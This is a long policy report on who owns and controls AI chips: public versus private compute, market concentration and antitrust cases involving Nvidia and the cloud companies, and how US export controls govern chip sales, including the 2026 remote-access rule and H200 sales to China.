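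Government decisions about data centres affect where chips run, and sometimes which chips a company buys. Some Chinese local governments cut electricity bills for data centres that use Chinese chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the central government had told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign chips. But permits give a government strong influence only before construction, because cutting off electricity to a running site also stops the work that the government's own citizens and agencies do there.

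Some governments can requisition property, meaning take it by compulsion, in an emergency or war. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations that allow this. China's defence mobilisation law lets the state requisition civilian property in wartime. An American president has less freedom to do this. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

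No government is publicly known to have requisitioned AI chips. In the closest recent case, the Dutch government used a 1952 law in September 2025 to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of basic chips for cars and other products. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, carmakers ran short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. An AI data centre would be even harder to take over, because it needs the owner's engineers, software and passwords to keep working.

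### Is it worth owning more?

Research access is the best argument for publicly owned chips, because most university groups cannot afford to rent many. The EU's AI factories give small firms free computing power and technical help, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories*. A public centre can also support work with no commercial value, or let outsiders test companies' claims about their models.

Free computing still has to be rationed. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats pooled compute as a commons, a shared resource where one person's use leaves less for others, and argues that it needs clear rules on who may use it and what they owe in return. EuroHPC JU takes about a month to review an AI research proposal, four months for a large scientific project and six for the largest. A start-up with money and a deadline would probably rent from a cloud company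 instead.

Independence is a weaker argument for the programmes as governments have designed them. DW (2026) reported that the Commission wants gigafactories to reduce Europe's reliance on American firms. But the sites will probably run on American chips, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure them. American hyperscalers may also become the main early customers, although bidders have to show how they would find more European customers over time. Open Future points out that the services hyperscalers sell from a gigafactory may be exempt from the site's sovereignty conditions.

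Public machines also fall behind quickly. Italy's next AI factory system, which EuroHPC JU ordered in April 2026, will have just over 8,000 Blackwell GPUs and a training speed of 82 exaflops, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Floods Europe With 35 Supercomputers Spanning 23 Countries*. JUPITER, which was Europe's largest machine when it opened in September 2025, has three times as many chips and is rated at 80 exaflops. If both figures are for 8-bit calculations, as the chips' specifications suggest, the mid-sized Italian system will match JUPITER's speed.

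That is a serious problem for a government that wants to train frontier models, but less so for one that wants to support research. JUPITER will run as fast next year as it does now, and a university group training a modest model does not need the newest chip. Investors will bear most of the risk of chips becoming outdated at the gigafactories, where the EU will buy only computing time.

More chips will not help much if the people who could use them are elsewhere. CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, agrees that Europe needs more compute but found that, in placing the factories, the EU had favoured a wide geographic spread and existing supercomputer sites over established AI hubs. Researchers can use a distant machine over the internet, so the factories' location matters less for computing than for the EU's hope that talent and companies will gather around them.

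In an emergency, the size of the private stock matters more than anything governments own. One per cent of the five hyperscalers' holdings at the end of 2025 was about 140,000 H100e, more than the four public fleets in the table that can be converted to H100e. The US government could probably get that much computing power sooner through contracts and priority orders than by building it. Most other governments have far fewer private chips on their territory and little legal power over the companies that own them, so they have a stronger reason to buy their own.

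## What concentration means for competition

A government that owns few chips can still apply competition law to the companies that own most of them. The law restricts mergers, contracts and conduct that weaken competition in a particular market, though it does not forbid a company to be large. An authority must therefore first decide which market it is examining. AI chips involve three markets. Nvidia, AMD and a few others sell the chips, cloud companies and neoclouds rent them out, and developers such as OpenAI use them to offer AI models.

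Some companies compete in more than one of these markets. Google designs chips, rents them to Anthropic and sells models that compete with Anthropic's. Most complaints about concentration involve companies like this, which could use their strength in one market to hold back rivals in another.

### How concentrated each market is

Epoch AI's ownership estimates are enough to work out a minimum HHI for chip ownership. Google has about 25 per cent of the world's AI compute and the five hyperscalers have 71 per cent, which leaves 46 per cent for the other four. The sum of the squares is smallest if those four are equal, at 11.5 per cent each:

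25² + (4 × 11.5²) = 625 + 529 = 1,154

The true figure is somewhat higher, because Microsoft has bought far more chips than Oracle. If Microsoft held 20 per cent, Meta 11.5, Amazon 9 and Oracle 5.5, the index would be nearly 1,270. Even if one company held all of the 17 per cent with no named owner, the index would be about 1,600, still below the US threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market.

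| Market | What the shares measure | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, including custom chips | compute sold up to the end of 2025 | at least 4,400 |
| AI chips on general sale | the same, without Google's and Amazon's chips | about 7,600 |
| Chip ownership | compute owned at the end of 2025 | about 1,150 to 1,300 |
| Cloud services of all kinds | revenue in 2025 | 1,410 |
| AI models | use on one platform, July 2026 | about 1,150 |

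Nvidia's share of chip sales depends on whether Google's and Amazon's own chips count as competition. Those chips account for about 5 million of the 20 million H100e sold. Excluding them raises Nvidia's share from 66 per cent to about 87 per cent, close to the 86 per cent that Akimitsu takes from analysts' estimates. Neoclouds cannot buy Amazon's Trainium chips and until recently could not buy Google's TPUs, so the higher share better reflects their options.

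Akimitsu's index for AI models is based on usage data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. The largest provider on OpenRouter had 19 per cent of use in July 2026, and no other reached 16 per cent. But OpenRouter attracts developers who want to switch between models, and its data exclude everyone who uses ChatGPT directly, so the market as a whole is probably more concentrated.

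Akimitsu concludes that public debate focuses on the least concentrated part of the industry, while the worst bottlenecks are under foreign or state control, where antitrust law can't reach them. This fairly describes lithography and packaging, but not Nvidia, an American company that authorities in several countries have investigated.

An ownership index of 1,154 is equivalent to 8.7 owners of equal size, so a lab that one cloud company turns away seems to have plenty of alternatives. A neocloud that Nvidia turned away would have very few. However, the ownership index includes chips that nobody else can rent, because Meta has no cloud business and Google keeps about half of its compute for itself. Excluding those chips, along with SpaceXAI's and China's, gives an index of roughly 1,200 to 1,350 for rentable chips at the end of 2025. The higher figure assumes that Microsoft had half of the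 compute that it, Amazon and Oracle owned between them.

In a shortage, most of those chips are already rented. Labs compete for the ones that are free or soon will be, and no one has measured how concentrated that part of the market is.

High prices at one stage can also add to high prices at the next, a result Akimitsu cites from a 1950 paper by the economist Joseph Spengler. Suppose a unit of compute costs $20 to provide, and customers rent 100 units minus one for every dollar of the price. A monopolist that both made and rented out the chips would charge $60 and rent out 40 units. If one monopolist made the chips and sold them to another that rented them out, the first would charge $60, the second would charge $80, and customers would rent only 20 units. This example describes the current market poorly, because a lack of components limits output more than pricing does. The effect would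 matter more once the shortage ended.

The HHI is also mainly a test for mergers, which raise it by twice the product of the two companies' shares. If Google bought CoreWeave, the HHI for ownership would rise by 2 × 25 × 4.25, or about 210 points. US agencies consider an increase of more than 100 points significant in a highly concentrated market. Google could add the same amount of compute by ordering new chips, and no agency would review the order.

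### Refusing or delaying supply

A cloud company that refuses to rent chips to an independent lab loses the rental income, so refusing is profitable only if the company gains more elsewhere. Suppose the rental would bring the cloud company $1 billion in profit, and that without the chips the lab would lose customers worth $4 billion in profit to its competitors. If a fifth of that business moved to the cloud company's own models, the company would gain $0.8 billion, so it would do better to rent out the chips.

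If the cloud company also owns 15 per cent of another lab, and that lab picks up 40 per cent of those customers, the company's share of the lab's extra profit is $0.24 billion. This brings its total gain from refusing to $1.04 billion, slightly more than it would earn by renting. In a shortage, refusing is much more profitable than renting, because another tenant will take the chips at the same price.

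The US Federal Trade Commission raised this concern in a 2025 staff study, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, which covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In 2023, one of the cloud companies wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of GPU capacity but couldn't sign long contracts. This is good evidence of a shortage, but it does not show that the company wanted to protect its partner. The evidence behind reports that Nvidia has delayed orders to punish disloyal customers is also weak.

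Proving a motive might not be enough to win a case. American law generally lets a company choose its customers, and the Supreme Court's 2004 decision in *Verizon v. Trinko* left only narrow exceptions. European law puts stricter duties on dominant companies.

### Favouring an in-house lab

A cloud company can also help its own lab in less visible ways, such as using what it knows about its tenants. The FTC found that at least one cloud company could see its partner's customer numbers. At least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. Another described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive.

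One contract effectively stopped the developer from releasing a model on its own service before the model was available on the cloud company's platform. Such a restriction makes it harder for a developer to win customers from the cloud company that rents it computing power.

In return, some labs received discounts much larger than certain publicly advertised ones, although the FTC could not tell how these compared with other private deals. The labs also got help from the cloud companies' engineers and access to their business customers. The cloud companies have legitimate uses for some of the information too, since they must plan data centres years ahead.

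So far, any favouritism has not kept the independent labs small. OpenAI used about as much compute as Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have grown quickly since. Favouritism may still have slowed smaller labs, which have less to offer a cloud company.

### Bundling chips with networking and software

Nvidia increasingly sells complete systems. Its Vera Rubin generation includes GPUs, central processors, networking and a chip based on Groq's technology. Bundling can exclude a rival that makes only one of these products, even if that product is good and cheap.

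Suppose Nvidia charged $100 for chips and $20 for networking, but $110 for both. A customer that bought its networking from another company would still pay $100 for the chips, so the other company could charge at most $10 to match the price of the bundle. If networking cost $12 to make, even a rival as efficient as Nvidia would lose money.

These prices are invented, and Nvidia keeps its real discounts secret. Nvidia reported that its networking revenue rose 18 per cent in the quarter to July 2026, the same rate as its data-centre revenue as a whole. This suggests many customers buy chips and networking equipment together, but it doesn't show why. They may want parts that work well together, and Nvidia attributes much of its performance to designing all the parts jointly.

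Software can tie customers to Nvidia even without discounts. Developers have written code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, since 2007, and moving that code to other chips takes time and skilled staff. Nvidia's licence also restricts the use of CUDA's output to make programs run on other companies' chips. The cost of moving matters less to the largest labs than to a university group with 100 chips. Anthropic, for example, already uses three kinds of chip and can spread the cost of adapting its software over more than a million H100e.

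### Tying investment to cloud spending

According to the FTC, the three partnerships it studied involved more than $20 billion of investment. Much of the money returned to the investors as cloud revenue, which FTC staff called "circular spending". Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic, for example, and Anthropic promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. Google invested $2.55 billion, and Anthropic promised to spend at least $3 billion with Google.

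Such a deal can shut out a cloud company that offers cheaper chips but doesn't have billions to invest. The deal also protects the investor. One cloud company noted internally that it could resell the capacity or use it itself if its partner failed. At least one company had said publicly that it negotiated investments and cloud contracts separately, but the FTC found documents in which several companies linked the two.

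These particular commitments matter much less now. Anthropic's original promise to Amazon comes to $800 million a year, while Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI used to rent only from Microsoft but now has at least four other suppliers. The investments also helped create two of the strongest competitors to the investors' own models.

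Nvidia's deals raise the same concern on a larger scale, especially its guarantee for the Ohio campus, which must use Nvidia chips almost exclusively. LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reports that Nvidia's financing of neoclouds may also expose it to an antitrust suit. A court would probably examine whether the contracts stop neoclouds from buying AMD's chips. Kress mentioned no such condition when she described the revenue guarantees in August. The guarantees could even lower rents, because a neocloud with a smaller risk of bankruptcy can borrow more cheaply.

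### Buying up capacity

A company could order more chips than it needs so that its rivals get fewer. The FTC quotes a cloud company that complained internally of "hoarding behavior" by a few large customers that had steep discounts. Nvidia's $390 billion of supply commitments could similarly leave less supply for other chip designers.

Hoarding chips is expensive because they lose value quickly. If a $40,000 chip lasts five years, leaving 100,000 of them idle wastes about $800 million a year. A company would do this only if holding back its rivals was worth more than that. SpaceX instead rented its spare chips to two competitors.

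A company would more plausibly order early and find a use for every chip it receives. Its rivals would still get fewer chips, but a court would have trouble distinguishing this from sensible planning. The Supreme Court ruled in *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007) that a rival suing over excessive purchases must show that the buyer sold its own products at a loss as a result and was likely to recover that loss later. Few companies in this market could meet that test.

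### What the authorities have done

The FTC's study is the most detailed official account of how cloud companies and labs deal with each other, but it did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The staff wrote that it was not a formal legal or economic analysis. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson and fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak supported publishing the study but objected to its section on possible harm, which they said readers should skip or read with "tremendous skepticism".

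The objection was reasonable, since the staff had documents from only the five companies in the partnerships and none from rivals that might have suffered, but it does not weaken what the staff learned about the contracts. President Trump made Ferguson the FTC's chairman a few days later. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), by the law firm Troutman, described the study's significance as still uncertain in August 2025. Ferguson had also written, though, that the FTC must stop large technology companies from controlling AI developers to protect themselves from competition.

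#### The Groq deal

The US Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its deal with the chip start-up Groq to avoid antitrust review. Nvidia agreed in December 2025 to pay $17 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology, and hired several Groq executives, including founder Jonathan Ross. The department began its inquiry soon afterwards and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), which cites the *New York Times*.

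Companies must report large mergers to the US government in advance, but a non-exclusive licence and a round of hiring are normally two separate, ordinary transactions. The Justice Department would have to show that together they worked like a merger. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that Groq still exists and can license its technology to others, but may no longer be able to compete as it did before. Nvidia told Reuters that the deal promoted innovation and benefited consumers. It can at least point to a Groq-based system that was in full production by August 2026.

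An ordinary merger between Nvidia and Groq would hardly have changed the HHI. If Nvidia had 66 per cent of the market and Groq 0.1 per cent, the index would have risen by 13 points. Any harm to competition would come from losing the stronger rival Groq might have become.

Reuters reported that the department could fine Nvidia but is unlikely to try to undo the deal. In 2025 the maximum fine for failing to report a merger was about $53,000 a day, or $19 million a year. A full year's fine would be roughly 0.1 per cent of what Nvidia paid, too little to discourage similar deals.

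#### Europe and China

French investigators raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023 during an inquiry into cloud computing, and later opened a separate case on the company. In a 2024 market study, the French competition authority warned that the industry depended too heavily on CUDA. It was also concerned about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave. In July 2026, the authority's chief investigator said the case was "nearing the end" but gave no date for a ruling (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*).

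French law allows fines of up to 10 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. Based on Nvidia's expected sales this fiscal year, the maximum would be more than $40 billion, although authorities rarely come close to it. An order to change Nvidia's contracts or software licence could matter more than a fine.

In late 2024, the European Commission asked Nvidia's customers and rivals whether the company bundled its products. That December it approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, which makes software for dividing work among GPUs. The Commission thought Nvidia was probably dominant in data-centre GPUs, but found that customers would still have other software options.

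China's case concerns Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. The Chinese regulator had approved the purchase on conditions, including that Nvidia not force customers to buy chips and networking products together. It opened an investigation in December 2024, and in September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law. Both announcements came during trade disputes with the United States, so it is hard to tell how much concern about competition motivated them.

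In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority found in July 2025 that competition in cloud services was not working well. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of the British market and Google had 5 to 10 per cent, which gives an HHI of at least 1,825. Akimitsu's worldwide figure for the same industry, 1,410, is below the American threshold. The authority's inquiry group recommended investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft should face special conduct rules. The inquiry covered cloud services in general, and most of its findings are not about AI chips.

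Competition authorities from the G7 countries met in Paris on 4 December 2026 to discuss the main inputs to AI, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Signs of competition

Custom chips are Nvidia's most serious competition. Google gets its TPUs for well under half the price of comparable Nvidia chips, and has begun to sell them to outsiders. But a company has to be very large to design its own chip or negotiate for a gigawatt of TPUs. Nvidia expects about half of its data-centre business to come from its other buyers, which it describes as "customers with no interest in designing their own custom silicon", and it faces much weaker competition for that half.

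Neoclouds have made the rental market less concentrated. Nvidia expects their capacity to grow 2.7-fold during 2026, from about 3 gigawatts to 8. The world's stock of compute would grow about 2.3-fold over the same period at the rate Epoch AI measured. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so neoclouds are probably gaining share, although hyperscalers rent some of their capacity.

Rental prices are harder to interpret as evidence of market power. Amazon cut its rental price for H100s by about 44 per cent in June 2025, as one would expect in a competitive market when new chips arrive. Prices across the market then rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026. That rise could reflect owners' market power, but prices also rise in a competitive market when demand exceeds a fixed supply.

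Profit margins are more informative. Economists often measure market power with the Lerner index, which is the gap between a product's price and the cost of making one more unit, as a share of the price. The index is zero in a perfectly competitive market, and Nvidia's gross margin of about 75 per cent implies an index of roughly 0.75. This figure overstates Nvidia's power, because the price must also pay for research and because any scarce product earns a high margin. But Nvidia expects its margin to fall only slightly, and it attributes that fall to the cost of memory rather than to cheaper rivals.

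Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the best evidence that a developer can compete without owning a large share of the world's chips. Chinese companies hold just over 5 per cent of AI compute. Yet their open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of use on OpenRouter in July 2026, according to Akimitsu. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in less than two months. It put the training cost at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

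A start-up can use an open-weight model to avoid paying OpenAI, but it still has to rent compute to run it, often from one of the same cloud companies. Open-weight models therefore increase competition among developers far more than among chip owners. They may also help chip owners by giving more companies a reason to rent.

### Possible remedies

| Remedy | What it would change | Main difficulty |
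|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | chip sellers and cloud companies serve similar customers on the same terms | regulators need access to order books |
| Separation | no company both rents out chips and runs a frontier lab | labs lose major investors |
| Limits on bundling and exclusive deals | customers can combine Nvidia's chips with other products | joint design may improve performance |
| Easier switching | customers can leave a cloud company without high fees | little effect on frontier labs |
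| Wider merger review | authorities can examine deals that combine licences and hiring | a start-up's future is hard to predict |

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have proposed separation and equal-treatment rules for AI, modelled on older rules for railways and telephone networks. Separation would remove a company's incentive to favour its own AI lab, but it would break up Google's combination of chips, data centres and models, which produces Nvidia's strongest competition. Equal treatment is less drastic. It would help small buyers most if it covered delivery dates as well as prices, though it would not stop large buyers from ordering earlier.

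Banning exit fees, which cloud providers charge customers to move their data out, is useful for ordinary customers. The EU's Data Act is due to ban most of these fees from January 2027. But the saving would be trivial for a frontier lab. Moving 10 petabytes of data at 5 cents a gigabyte costs $500,000, while OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. Long contracts and a lack of available chips do much more to stop a lab from switching providers.

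Wider merger review has already worked in Britain. When Microsoft licensed technology from the AI developer Inflection in 2024 and hired most of its staff, the British authority treated the deal as a merger, examined it and cleared it. A similar rule in the United States would have let officials assess the Groq deal before it took effect. The French authority has also suggested that large technology companies disclose more about their minority stakes in AI developers. Both measures cost less than breaking up a company, and neither prevents harmless investments.

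A ban on exclusive deals would be most useful where a supplier's money pays for the customer's site. Nvidia could still guarantee a neocloud's income, but the neocloud could fill part of its building with AMD's chips. Nvidia would probably then offer fewer guarantees, since it provides them largely to sell its own hardware. An authority could reduce that problem by limiting the length of exclusive deals instead of banning them, so that other suppliers could compete for a site when its first chips wear out.

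None of these remedies would produce more chips while memory and packaging are scarce. If an authority forced Nvidia to give up some of its reserved supply, AMD could build more chips and Nvidia would build fewer. Buyers might gain from lower prices and a second supplier, but total compute would stay about the same. Akimitsu therefore looks to industrial policy, such as public support for new factories, to ease the bottlenecks further up the supply chain.

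## How export controls decide who may buy

Export controls have greatly changed who gets AI chips, while competition law has so far had little effect. A German company can generally buy as many Nvidia chips as it can pay for. A Saudi company needs permission from the US government, and a Chinese company may get permission, but only for older models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes these rules and issues the licences, even though TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan.

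### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The United States controls foreign-made chips through its foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to an item made abroad if the item is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. Nvidia designs its chips in California with American software, and TSMC makes them with American machines. Almost every advanced chip relies on at least one of these, so the rule also covers most chips from designers outside the United States. A manufacturer that ignored the rule could lose access to the machines and software it depends on.

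The rule used to apply only to certain destinations and buyers. The *AI Diffusion Rule*, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in January 2025, extended it worldwide. BIS cancelled most of the *AI Diffusion Rule* in November 2026 but kept this worldwide scope, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Whether a chip subject to US law needs a licence depends on how powerful it is, where it is going, where the buyer has its headquarters and what the buyer will use it for.

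BIS measures power as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. The strictest category covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if they have at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre of processor. Without this density test, a designer could sell several small chips that together did the work of a restricted one. A lower category covers somewhat weaker chips.

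Exporters need a licence to send AI chips to more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Iran and North Korea, and to two other groups of countries, which include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The official text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, in line with a presidential order.

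A company also needs a licence if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in an embargoed country or Macau, wherever the chips are going. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the controls by setting up a German subsidiary. In the five newly added countries, American companies and their subsidiaries can receive chips without a licence, provided the exporter reports the shipments.

Until November, the buyer's plans for renting out the chips mattered much less. BIS had advised in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy.

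A seller now needs a licence if it knows that an overseas data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in an embargoed country or Macau. This threshold equals about 760 H100e, or fewer than five racks of Blackwell chips. The 2,048 H800 chips that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model total about 32 million TPP, so the rule can cover a training job little more than a third that size. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media.

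### A sale from start to finish

Suppose a neocloud based in Singapore orders 10,000 Nvidia B200s for a data centre in Malaysia. TSMC makes them with American equipment, so US law applies. Each B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, more than seven times the 4,800 threshold. Malaysia is on the new list, and the neocloud is not American, so the exporter needs a licence.

The exporter must then find out who owns the neocloud. If its ultimate parent is Chinese, BIS will presume it should refuse the licence. If the owners are Singaporean, the exporter still has to ask about the neocloud's customers. The neocloud's 10,000 chips total 360 million TPP, so renting about 330 of them to one Chinese company would pass the 12 million limit. BIS would then have a separate reason to review the sale, which it would do case by case.

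The neocloud's obligations continue after delivery. If it signs up a large Chinese customer a year later, it needs a licence then. The table shows how the result changes for other buyers of the same chips, assuming none of them rents more than the limit to a company from an embargoed country.

| Buyer's ultimate headquarters | Data centre | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Malaysia | yes |
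| United States | Malaysia | no, if the exporter files reports |
| Germany | Germany | no |
| Saudi Arabia | Saudi Arabia | yes |
| China | Germany | yes, and BIS presumes refusal |
| China | China | yes, and BIS presumes refusal |

Under the official text, the new control depends on where the customer is headquartered, and the data centre can be in any foreign country. A press report, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), instead described the control as covering data centres in embargoed countries.

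Data centres that were already renting this much compute to such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule is in force, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January and could still change it. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore's government is studying the effects and that the crackdown could "snuff out" the region's data-centre boom. That outcome seems unlikely while American companies can still build there without licences. The risk is greater for local neoclouds, because lenders may hesitate to fund a site whose chips might never get approval.

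### What changed between 2022 and 2025

BIS released its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, as part of a rule aimed at China's purchase, production and development of semiconductors, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. A chip needed a licence for China if it reached the 4,800 threshold and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia left its processors unchanged, slowed their connections to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800.

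In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the connection test and added the density test, which brought the H800 under the controls. It also extended the licence requirement to many more countries, including those in the Gulf, and to Chinese-owned companies everywhere. BIS described these changes as reinforcing the 2022 controls, but they also affected buyers with no ties to China.

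Nvidia then designed the H20 for Chinese customers. Its TPP of 2,368 was just below the lower category's threshold of 2,400. However, it could read its memory faster than an H100 could, so it was much better at running models than one would expect from its TPP.

The diffusion rule of January 2025 would have limited how many AI chips most countries could buy. About 18 close allies could have bought freely, while most other countries would each have had an allocation of roughly 50,000 H100e through 2027, less than a fifth of the compute Anthropic now rents at Colossus 1 alone. BIS would have presumed approval until a country reached its allocation and refused licences after that, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

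Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after companies and allied governments had protested. The country limits therefore never blocked a sale, and BIS formally withdrew them in November 2026.

In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue from these sales. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20, citing security concerns. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October.

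### Selling the H200 to China

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has nearly seven times the total processing performance of the H20, which his administration had restricted eight months earlier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, sets the terms. The bureau now reviews these sales case by case instead of presuming refusal.

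The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well within both limits, at about 15,800 and 4,800. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, at roughly 20,900 and 6,000, while the B200 exceeds both limits.

The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order for advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times, or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American buyers. Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American users, it could send at most 500,000 to China, which would increase China's stock of about 1 million H100e by half.

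The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States. According to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the relaxed policy applies only to exports from the United States, and BIS still presumes it will refuse a licence to ship the same chip to China from elsewhere.

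An H200 made in Taiwan must therefore travel through the United States, where the importer pays a 25 per cent tariff. *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, links this arrangement to Trump's demand for 25 per cent of the revenue. The government probably collects the money when the chips enter the country because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

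#### Why sales have been so small

NVIDIA told investors that licensed H200 sales to customers based in China made up less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026. One per cent would have been about $890 million, or roughly 30,000 chips if priced at $30,000 each. The company left revenue from data-centre chips for China out of its forecasts, citing "ongoing geopolitical uncertainty".

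The American conditions partly explain this. They add cost, paperwork and a detour to every shipment, and BIS can still refuse a licence. The supply condition is particularly awkward for Nvidia, which expects shortages until at least January 2028. Unless BIS treats long waits as normal lead times, Nvidia would have trouble promising that no American order will be delayed.

The Chinese government has also held sales back. In December 2025, days after Trump's announcement, his AI adviser David Sacks said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Sacks was defending the policy and had no inside knowledge of Chinese decisions, but other evidence supports his claim. The Chinese government had already told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign chips. Press reports in January described customs officials turning H200s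 away, and then a first conditional approval for a few large companies. Chinese officials want domestic companies to buy from Huawei and Cambricon, and the H20 dispute had shown how suddenly American supply could stop.

Nvidia has little reason to push for more H200 sales to China. It said these sales reduce its profit margin, and it can sell nearly everything else it makes at a higher margin. We can't tell from the revenue figure which of these causes matters most. Many unused licences would suggest that the main cause is the Chinese government or weak demand, while a long list of pending applications would suggest that it is BIS.

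### Does concentrated production make compute governable?

In 2024 Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI. As Akimitsu summarises their argument, compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and comes from an extremely concentrated supply chain. A large training run needs thousands of chips and enough electricity for a town, which is difficult to hide. A seller can refuse to supply a chip, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Officials can count chips and add up their processing speeds. Because so few companies make the chips, officials can govern compute by regulating a handful of firms.

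The licensing system depends heavily on this concentration. If 50 companies in 20 countries made advanced chips without American tools, a buyer that BIS refused could go elsewhere. US controls were enough to cut Huawei off from TSMC. Akimitsu sees export controls as a way to contest bottlenecks that antitrust law cannot reach. He draws on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who distinguish between using a central position to deny access and using it to gather information. Export licensing does both, because BIS can refuse a buyer and applicants for H200 licences must name remote users linked to China or seven other places.

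The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also made manufacturers help enforce the rules. Under its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), foundries and chip packagers must check the designers that order from them. They have to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise, and the November 2026 rule leaves them fewer ways to do so. BIS introduced these checks after analysts found a processor made by TSMC in one of Huawei's AI chips. TSMC had apparently made it for another customer, so even a company that makes nearly all the world's leading chips may not know where they will end up.

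The argument is strongest for a chip's first sale, because TSMC and Nvidia know what they ship. After delivery, millions of chips are spread across thousands of buildings, and any owner might resell them or rent them out. Concentrated production is little help in tracking them at that stage.

Officials also can't determine where to set the threshold from how concentrated computing power is. Nvidia redesigned its products twice to stay just below the limits. DeepSeek trained V3 on one of these redesigned products, using far fewer chips than American labs used for their leading models. As developers learn to do more with each chip, a fixed limit on compute restricts their models less. A lower limit would catch more of these cases but would also burden universities and small companies.

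The US government also relies on other governments, because ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean. Those governments have mostly cooperated, but each restriction costs their companies sales and gives China another reason to develop substitutes. Sastry and colleagues themselves warned that badly designed controls on compute could harm privacy and concentrate power.

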